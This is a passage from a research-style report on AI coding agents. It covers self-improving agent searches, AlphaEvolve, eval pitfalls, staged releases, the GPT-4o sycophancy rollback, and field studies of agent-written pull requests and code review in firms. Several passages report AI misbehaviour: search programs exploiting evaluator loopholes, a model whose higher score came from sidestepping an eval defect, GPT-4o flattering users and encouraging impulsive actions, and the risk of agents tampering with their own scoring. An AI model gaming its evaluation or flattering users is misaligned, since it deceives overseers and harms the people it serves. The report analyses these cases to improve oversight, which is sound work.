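On Polyglot, about two thirds of the gain remained on the full benchmark, which includes the 50 tasks used in the search. The starting agent did equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Much of the difference probably comes from choosing the highest scorer on so few tasks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, where most tasks involve a single file, improved only weakly on SWE-bench Verified, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, and the best result on SWE-bench Verified only roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent.

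The archive kept any agent that still ran and could edit code, even if its score had dropped. In the line of changes that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified, the score twice fell below the previous version's, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both changes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each change built on the latest version, the agents did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. A team can keep a worse but promising version on a separate branch and let an agent build on it there, without giving that version to customers.

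A 2026 survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This comes closer to judging a change by how well later changes can build on it, which ordinary acceptance rules ignore. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a third, Hyperagents, in which the agent can also edit the procedure that modifies it. Preventing an agent from tampering with its scoring becomes more important as it gains the ability to edit more of the loop.

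AlphaEvolve's results have held up well in use. One of its scheduling rules has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and had been running for more than a year when Google DeepMind reported it. Another of its changes cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20% (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2026). Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use the system since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

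These cases suit a score because speed and storage are easy to measure and close to what Google wants, but the score doesn't measure maintainability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that an early program from the classifier search was a small variation on a known design, while the one from the end of the run had complicated gating and regularisation. Such structural decay would make the program harder for the next engineer to change without lowering its score.

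### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator unless the score rises smoothly as a program gets closer to the goal. In a related project, described in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians had to check whether an apparently perfect score came from a weak set of test cases or a fault in the scoring. They could do this partly because the search could edit only one function, while the test cases and scoring stayed fixed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

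The software that runs the eval may also be at fault. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Buleandra, who works at Anthropic, saw a newer model do much better than an older one on database questions. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the eval. Fixing the defect removed much of the improvement. An automatic rule would have accepted the higher score, so someone should read a few transcripts whenever a score jumps.

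A separate check can be much stricter than the score that guides the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used ordinary computer arithmetic during the search, where small rounding errors can make a result look better than it is. The final check converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, rounding any remaining quantity in the direction that could only weaken the result. This check can use more compute than the search score because it needs to run only once, while the score is computed thousands of times.

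### What running software reveals

An eval covers the cases that a team has collected, whereas live use covers whatever customers do. The main live signals differ in speed and in what they miss:

| Signal | Catches | Usual delay | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Crashes and failed payments | Minutes to hours | Wrong results that cause no error |
| Response time (latency) | Slow code and overloaded servers | Minutes to hours | Slowness in rarely used features |
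| A/B test | Changes in what users do | Days to weeks | Slow effects, and the reason for an effect |
| User feedback | Problems nobody expected | Hours to months | Problems that users don't notice or report |

A staged release limits the damage while these signals arrive. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders a day, of which 0.2% normally fail. It gives a new version 5% of the orders, or about 125 in six hours, and an automatic rule restores the old version if three or more of them fail. If a bug makes 4% of orders fail, the rule has about a seven in eight chance of triggering within six hours. On average, five orders fail in that time, compared with 100 in a full release. The rule would wrongly roll back a good version about once in 460 releases.

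If the bug is smaller and only doubles the failure rate to 0.4%, the same rule has just a 1.4% chance of catching it within six hours. The rule would never catch a bug that still gives members a discount the shop has withdrawn, since those orders succeed. Rolling back the code also doesn't undo what the code has already done, such as charging the wrong price or saving data in a format that the old version can't read.

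In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but detecting small effects takes many users. If 5.0% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 5.1% takes about 750,000 visitors per version (for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). With 200,000 visitors a day, the test lasts more than a week, during which an agent can produce dozens more changes.

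### Finding the change responsible

If 50 changes go live in a week and payments start to fail, an engineer or agent can usually find the cause by repeated halving. Testing the version after the first 25 changes shows which half contains the fault, and about six such tests identify the change. This works when each test is quick and has a clear result. If the problem is a small drop in sales and each test takes a week, the search takes about six weeks.

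Alternatively, the team can put each change behind its own switch and turn the switches on at random for different users. All 50 tests can then run at once on the same users. But at the usual 5% significance level, two or three of the 50 changes would appear to matter even if none did, so the team should repeat any surprising result. Some changes, such as a new database format, can't be turned on for only some users.

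Separate tests may also miss changes that do harm only in combination. The team can measure the total effect by keeping a small random group of users on last month's version and comparing them with everyone else. This can show that a series of apparently good changes has made the product worse, though it does not identify the cause.

### Learning from what users reply

Users seldom rate software, but their next message often shows whether the last answer was good. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team used this information to train a coding model, drawing on 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. An LLM judge labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative, and separately noted whether a complaint was fair. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5%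 positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next request.

The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. The baseline imitated all of the assistant's work equally. The second method gave slightly more weight to work users had approved and slightly less to work they had rejected. The third, Span-KTO, pushed the model away from rejected work and towards approved work. On a private benchmark, Aone-bench, Span-KTO scored 28.1% and the baseline 14.8%. Span-KTO also did best on the four other benchmarks, beating the baseline by 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on a multilingual version.

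Since the baseline used the same sessions, the comparison isolates the value of the users' reactions. But the team compared the best saved version from each method, which favours lucky scores, and the largest gain came on an internal benchmark from the company that supplied the sessions. The benchmarks measure whether the model completes tasks and follows instructions, so they don't show whether users were happier with the new model.

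When the team gave no weight to work that users rejected, the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. With a weight of 0.8, it rose to 44.4%. An answer that ends in a complaint may still contain many useful steps, so a team that collects complaints about its own product should look for the step that went wrong before rejecting the whole change.

### An update that users approved of

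In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Although the update changed a model rather than ordinary code, OpenAI's rule for accepting it combined several of the signals described above.

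OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The evals looked good, but none of the evals used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

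The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added that same signal to the training. A model that learns to please users in the moment will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased. The testers' impressions were vague but more independent of the training signal than the ratings were.

The release began on Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it would have helped only if someone had been looking for the right problem, since the users in the small test had already approved.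 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evals and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. This will sometimes hold back a good update because a tester's concern is mistaken. A team can reduce these mistakes by investigating the concern before deciding, for example by writing 20 tasks that test for the suspected fault and running both versions on them.

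## What happens to agent-written code in public repositories

Across thousands of public GitHub repositories, researchers can see whether maintainers merge an agent's change, how soon someone rewrites it, and how the rest of the code develops. But nobody assigns the tasks at random, and researchers first have to work out which code an agent wrote.

### Identifying agent-written code

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of trace that agents leave. An agent may commit code under its own bot account, put a signature such as "Generated with Claude Code" in the commit message, or add its name to the developer's name. Some agents leave only a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md`. Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of the activity. In a snapshot from October 2025, Claude Code's bot account had 28,154 commits, but including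 commits with message signatures raised the total to 850,157, which is still a minimum.

Many studies use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened up to August 2025. The pull requests were identified by bot accounts, branch names such as `codex/`, and signatures in the descriptions. Codex opened 87% of them, and Claude Code only 5,137. But Codex has fewer identifiable commits than Claude Code, with 843, because projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when merging, which erases Codex's mark, while Claude Code often commits directly. A finding about "agents" may therefore apply mainly to whichever product the search method finds most often.

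The labels also contain errors. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive code changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had made all the changes in 6%. The rest were unclear. Human comparison groups may also contain unmarked agent code. Both errors tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

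### Why overall comparisons can mislead

Agents and people often do different kinds of work, which can affect their overall merge rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 of AIDev's pull requests and found that projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. If two agents both had these rates, but one submitted 70% documentation and 30% features and the other submitted the reverse, their overall merge rates would be 77% and 71%. In the real data, Codex had a higher overall rate than Devin (77.9% against 61.6%), but Devin did better on changes to tests (64.7% against 59.6%).

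*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that in a sample from June to August 2025, 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no GitHub stars, compared with 41% of people's. Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within about half a minute of being opened, so the developers had either looked at the code before opening the pull request or not reviewed it at all.

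### Merge rates and reasons for rejection

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others needed no revision, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision, 45% needed a bug fix.

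The larger 2026 studies found lower merge rates. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covered 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. Projects merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

Part of that gap comes from how the products work. Copilot can open a draft pull request on its own, but Codex opens one only after a person approves, so many bad Codex changes may never become pull requests. Pinna and colleagues counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and Copilot's rate in their sample was 68.0%. Across tasks, rates ranged from 84.0% for routine upkeep to 55.4% for performance improvements. On bug fixes, Codex reached 83.0%, Cursor 80.4% and Devin 45.6%. Claude Code had the highest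 rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), but the sample contained only 139 of its pull requests.

Nachuma and Zibran also tested what predicts whether a pull request is merged. Large changes were less likely to be merged, and so were pull requests whose author rewrote the branch's history during the review. Adding tests made no clear difference. Pull requests that received at least one review were much more likely to be merged, though reviewers may choose changes that already look promising. In a sample of 60 pull requests that the researchers read closely, the most common reason for rejection was disagreement about the design.

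Rejection is often weak evidence of a fault in the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear evidence of a technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were duplicates, abandoned work or similar cases, and 33.1% gave no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no reviewer corrections or change requests.

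In the notation used earlier, the merge rate is gs + (1 − g)f, so it rises when the agent produces more good changes but also when reviewers accept more bad ones. If half of the proposals are good and s is 0.95, increasing f from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the merge rate from 62.5% to 77.5%, but also raises the bad share of merged changes from 24% to 39%. A team that uses its merge rate to measure quality therefore needs to check a sample of the merged changes separately.

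### How long the code survives

Popescu and colleagues also tracked 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules) and 1,560 by people, checking them after three days, one week and three weeks. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines. The share was lower for every agent than for people at all three points. Churn was also higher for agents. Most human commits had a churn rate between 0 and 0.4, while many of Claude Code's had a rate between 0.8 and 1.

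The differences in survival were small. In random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, the human commit had the better survival rate 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did. The size of the changes probably explains some of the difference, since the median Claude Code pull request changed 376 lines and the median human one about 60. If every line had a 0.5% chance of being changed later, 74% of 60-line commits would survive unchanged, but only 15% of 376-line commits would. Size can't explain all of the difference, because Codex's pull requests were about as small as people's and its code still survived less well.

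The churn figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. The method measures churn from the first commit of a pull request, so some of the early rewriting may be ordinary revision during review. It also counts new lines in the same files, so a file under active development has a high churn rate even if nobody corrects anything.

Rahman and colleagues got a different result when they compared code within the same projects. They followed the lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories for at least five months. With equal weight for each pull request, developers modified agent lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The lower rate came from agents that a developer directs, mainly Copilot and Codex. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

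The difference was no longer significant when every line counted equally. To show why weighting matters, Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody changes. Counting lines gives a change rate of 91%, while counting pull requests gives 1%.

The same researchers then tried 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. For the agents that developers direct, almost no version found that the code changed sooner. So although Popescu and colleagues' sample shows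 more churn in agents' contributions, there is little evidence that a given project rewrites agent code sooner than its other code.

Survival is an ambiguous measure of quality. The copied discount rule in the order service, for instance, survives only because the next agent overlooks it. The reason for a modification is more informative, and bug fixes made up similar shares of the modifications to agent code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%). Reverts, which undo a whole commit, are a clearer sign of failure but are rare. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. They reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, more often than human commits (1.4% against 1.0%).

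### Projects that adopted Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured whole projects before and after they adopted the Cursor editor, because following individual lines cannot show what agents do to the rest of a codebase. They dated adoption by the first Cursor configuration file, which gave them 806 projects, and matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. For example, if complexity rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption would be 1.5/1.1, an increase of about 36%. This estimate assumes that both groups would have developed in the same way if neither had adopted Cursor.

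After adoption, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, and the number of added lines rose to several times its usual level, but neither gain lasted beyond two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% on average and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high for the six months shown.

Two studies from 2026 extend this to agents that open pull requests. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI editor. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the first group according to whether the project's files included instructions or settings for AI tools. The average changes after adoption were as follows, with an asterisk where the change could be chance:

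| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agent was the first AI tool | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agent came after an AI editor | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |
| Agent first, no AI instructions or settings | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| Agent first, with AI instructions or settings | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |

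The increases in complexity are consistent across the studies, but they are less certain than they appear in the table. He and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other statistical methods. One found no significant effect on warnings or complexity, with slightly negative estimates. That method splits the projects into small groups by adoption date, so it may have missed a real effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that complexity in projects with an earlier AI editor was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused all the increase.

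The benefit of written instructions is also uncertain. The estimates of +53% and +27% have wide margins of error, and the gap between them could plausibly be due to chance. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use better models, and some wrote them only after adopting agents. Still, a few pages of instructions take so little effort to write that a team could reasonably try them without waiting for better evidence.

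### Comparison with the laboratory sequences

The rise in complexity resembles the structural decay in the experiments where agents extended their own code. In repositories where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity was 21% above the expected level in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later.

But warnings and total complexity also grow when a project gains more code. He et al. used a further model to separate this effect from Cursor's, and growth in the codebase explained most of both increases. After accounting for that growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% rise is the closest field equivalent to erosion and verbosity, which also allow for a program's growth. It also suggests decay, but much more weakly than the laboratory results.

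The field data show less sign of the copying that was common in the laboratory. Agarwal et al. and He et al. found no clear rise in duplicated code. Denisov-Blanch et al. found a rise of about 15% both with and without instructions. However, they were reanalysing projects for which the earlier estimate was 8%, a rise that could have been due to chance. All three studies used SonarQube, a static-analysis tool that usually counts a copy only if it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens, so they may have missed shorter copies.

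We expect code to decay more slowly in real projects, because people write some of it and can fix problems that agents leave behind. The data also end in 2025, so they don't cover current models or projects where agents now make nearly every change.

It is harder to establish whether the extra complexity slows later work. He et al. found that projects added fewer lines after complexity or warnings had risen, which fits the idea that these problems build up and slow development. But the effect was too small to explain why Cursor's speed gain disappeared. They estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain, and they suggest that many developers had stopped using the tool. Added lines are also a poor measure of speed, since reusing existing code takes fewer lines than copying it.

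## How code review inside firms responds to agents

Public repositories show what happens to agents' code after it merges, but not whether a company gets more work done or how the extra code affects its reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied both questions in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software firms statistics about their own engineering teams. Jellyfish combines records from code-hosting sites, task trackers, calendars and staff lists with data on the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

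The paper has two recent versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The newest version, from November, covers 655 firms up to August 2026. The November figures in this report come from a summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The two versions cover different firms and periods, so their figures should not be combined in a calculation.

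### Comparing earlier and later adopters

Suppose firm A starts using agents in June and firm B starts the following January. Between May and September, monthly pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 at firm A and from 10 to 11 at firm B. Firm B has no agents yet, so its increase of one estimates how much firm A would have increased without them. The estimated effect of agents is the remaining three pull requests, or 30% of the original 10. From January on, firm B has agents too, so firm A has to be compared with a firm that still has none. Chen and Stratton's estimates are based on many comparisons of this kind, some of them with firms that never adopted agents.

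Like the study of projects that adopted Cursor, this method assumes that the groups would have developed in the same way without agents. A firm that bought agents because it was about to start a big project would break this assumption. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, whose length varies between firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. This argument is more convincing for firms that adopted a few months apart than for firms that never adopted.

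The comparison is also between whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the new tools, so the effect on someone who uses agents every day is probably larger than the firm's average.

### More code, but little more finished work

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
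| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

An issue is a task in the tracker Jira, and it counts as resolved once its code goes live. In the August version, the estimated effect on resolved issues was slightly positive but could have been chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The effect on completed projects and features was also small and uncertain. Firms might have been taking on bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

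Even at that upper limit of 12%, a firm would have opened about 10% more pull requests per resolved issue than before (1.23/1.12). In the November version, the increase is about 19% (1.357/1.137). Some of the additional pull requests may have been useful work that nobody had entered in Jira, such as small clean-ups.

The November estimate of 13.7% is above the August version's plausible range. The increase may have occurred because agents became more useful between March and August 2026, or because the set of firms was different. Agents certainly became more common. According to GitHub's count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March and over 40% in September. (Amplifying's lower figure for November counts only pull requests with a visible mark.) The August version therefore describes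 firms just before most of this growth.

### Poorer drafts or overloaded reviewers

Both versions found that review became slower. This may be because agents submit worse drafts, which reviewers have to send back more often, or because the drafts are as good as before but there are too many for reviewers to keep up with.

The best evidence for poorer drafts comes from the August version. Reviewers requested changes on 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% after it, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article that reports the same direction of change as the paper's abstract. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so the increase cannot be explained by reviewers having more lines to read. Overload alone would not explain it either, since hurried reviewers would be expected to request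 fewer changes.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence because Pipeline Mag also reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and AI tools wrote hardly any before adoption, people's own comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767). Formal requests for changes are less affected because they usually come from people.

Sending drafts back also adds to the load. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week, and each one that a reviewer sends back needs one further review:

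| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 123 |
| Share sent back | 13% | 25% |
| Reviews needed | 113 | 154 |

The team needs 41 more reviews a week. About 26 of these come from the higher number of pull requests and 15 from the higher share sent back, so on these assumptions volume adds more reviews than poorer quality does. Poorer drafts would add more to the workload if each one also took longer to read.

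A moderate rise in load can cause a large rise in waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, the average time from submission to decision is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's available time spent reviewing. If u is 0.6 and the load grows by 36%, u rises to 0.82 and the average time more than doubles. Firms can limit the delay by asking more people to review, and the share of workers who did reviews rose by 14% in the August version.

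The November version splits the delay into two parts. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. A shortage of reviewers would mainly lengthen the wait, while poor drafts would mainly lengthen the review, so both explanations seem partly right. But the review time probably includes a lot of waiting too. If it were all work, total review work would have more than doubled (1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15), while Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%. Much of the added review time may therefore be days when revised drafts were waiting for someone to look at them.

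Hiring may not help quickly, since 82.8% of reviews in the November data came from someone who already knew the code. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week.

### What flat bug reports imply

In the November version, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are stopping the additional bad drafts before they reach customers.

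If agents' drafts contain more bugs and the number of bug reports stays flat, reviewers must be catching a larger fraction of the bugs than before, because catching the same fraction would let more through. They may well be, since firms now put more labour into review. Alternatively, reviewers' additional requests may concern naming, design or missing tests, in which case the drafts are worse without containing more bugs.

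A third possibility is that the bugs exist but nobody has reported them yet, as with the shop's withdrawn discount. Jellyfish's customers also pay to monitor their engineering, and Woodruff points out that they are probably more disciplined than the average firm.

### Stricter approval rules

Firms may also have changed their rules when they adopted agents. The junior engineer described a new requirement for senior approval of AI-generated code, which the company introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen the queue, because few people can approve, and might increase requests for changes, because senior engineers tend to be more demanding. Both could happen even if agents' drafts were as good as people's.

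This was one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. But when a firm introduces a rule at the same time as agents, comparing earlier and later adopters cannot separate the effects of the two. The outages are another complication, because a firm that tightens its rules after real failures is responding to bad code.

A firm could distinguish between these explanations by checking its own records of pull requests that people wrote without agents. If reviewers are overloaded, those pull requests will also wait longer. If agents' drafts are poorer, or a stricter rule applies only to AI-generated code, requests for changes will rise mainly on the agents' work. To tell poorer drafts from a stricter rule, the firm could give reviewers a sample of changes without saying whether a person or an agent wrote each one, as METR did with open-source maintainers.

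### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. It combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers, and distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and submit a pull request.

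Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison with current non-users would be unreliable, because many of them privately use another AI tool. However, the year-earlier comparison may also count other changes over the year as effects of the tool. They checked for this error by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by confirming that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

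By the time developers had adopted all three generations, their output had grown by these factors:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180% gain in commits shrinks to a 30% gain in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through these stages in order, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking, coordination or design decisions. If AI speeds up only the early stages, the later ones limit the final output.

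How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Above one, enough of one input can largely replace the other. The estimate here is 0.25, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

For example, suppose that finished work depends equally on pull requests and review effort, so that 1% more of either adds about 0.5%. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, doubling pull requests without adding review raises finished work by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles finished work. Once pull requests are very plentiful, almost all further growth has to come from more review.

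The calculation holds human effort fixed at the later stages, but the firms Chen and Stratton studied moved people from coding to review, which should preserve more of the gain. The model also implies that a tool has more effect the later it is used in the process, because its gains have fewer stages to pass through. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the later bottlenecks.

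The table only weakly supports the idea that review is the main bottleneck. Most of the shrinkage occurs between lines of code and commits, before a reviewer normally sees anything. Agents may write longer code for the same task, or developers may throw much of it away. Releases are also an odd measure of finished work, since a project that releases monthly can put twice as much into each version without releasing more often.

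Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Poor quality could explain this, and so could the time people take to discover new apps. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other companies, where Chen and Stratton's evidence is more relevant.

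### The pressure to review faster

Chen and Stratton's November version includes a projection of software output to 2031. If review keeps its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not a reliable basis for planning, but they show why managers will want faster reviews.

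A firm can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make a change easier to understand. It can also approve more changes without anyone reading them. Woodruff points out that both shorten the time to approval, so a dashboard cannot show which one caused the drop. A team that sets a target for approval time should therefore also have someone re-review a random sample of approved changes and count the problems the first reviewer missed. In the earlier notation, this shows whether f has risen.

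In open-source projects, reviewers seem to have become less strict, but agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories from the AIDev dataset before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend.

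Developers in the comparison repositories may use AI without leaving a trace. Awan's result is therefore evidence against an effect of agents arriving in a particular project, but it does not show whether AI has changed reviewing habits in general.

Awan did find that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, one large change that seems to come from agents. Testing also improved slightly on all three measures, and developers' coding effort stayed about the same. A longer description may help a reviewer, or it may persuade the reviewer that a faulty change is correct, as happened with the AI reviewers described earlier.

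Reviewers got faster in Awan's study of open-source projects and slower in Chen and Stratton's study of firms, but the two results are compatible. Awan found little effect on reviews relative to a comparison group, while Chen and Stratton found a large effect relative to theirs. Firms often require an approval before every merge, so a shortage of reviewers delays merges, whereas a volunteer project with no such rule can merge the change without waiting.

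### Changes that no person reviews

Most evidence on how many agent changes merge without a human reviewer is indirect. In public code, the clearest sign is Popescu and colleagues' finding that half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged almost as soon as they were opened. Many of these were probably in personal projects, so half is not a good estimate for companies.

AI had not replaced human reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied by March 2026. Pipeline Mag, citing the August version of their paper, reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool, but that these tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. AI reviews could therefore have replaced human reviews on at most about one in nine pull requests. This doesn't count pull requests that merged with no review.

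A more recent survey suggests that AI review has become common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. The answers don't show whether a person also looks at the code, so the survey doesn't measure how many firms have given up human review, or what share of changes no person reviews.

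The other answers are also consistent with a shortage of reviewers. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45% of respondents, and half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. However, the sponsor benefits if readers conclude they need more review tools, and people with a review problem may be more likely to answer the survey.

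A firm can fairly easily measure what share of its agents' merged pull requests get a human review. For each one, it can check whether someone other than the person who assigned the task approved it, and how long after the last edit the approval came. If someone approves a 400-line change 20 seconds after the last edit, the record shows a human review even though the approver didn't have time to read the final code.

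### Production failures and maintainability

None of these studies measures how often merged changes cause failures in production. Chen and Stratton's closest measure is bug reports in Jira, where a spelling mistake and a day-long outage may each count as one report. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only from app ratings and downloads, and Awan measures only coding, testing and review.

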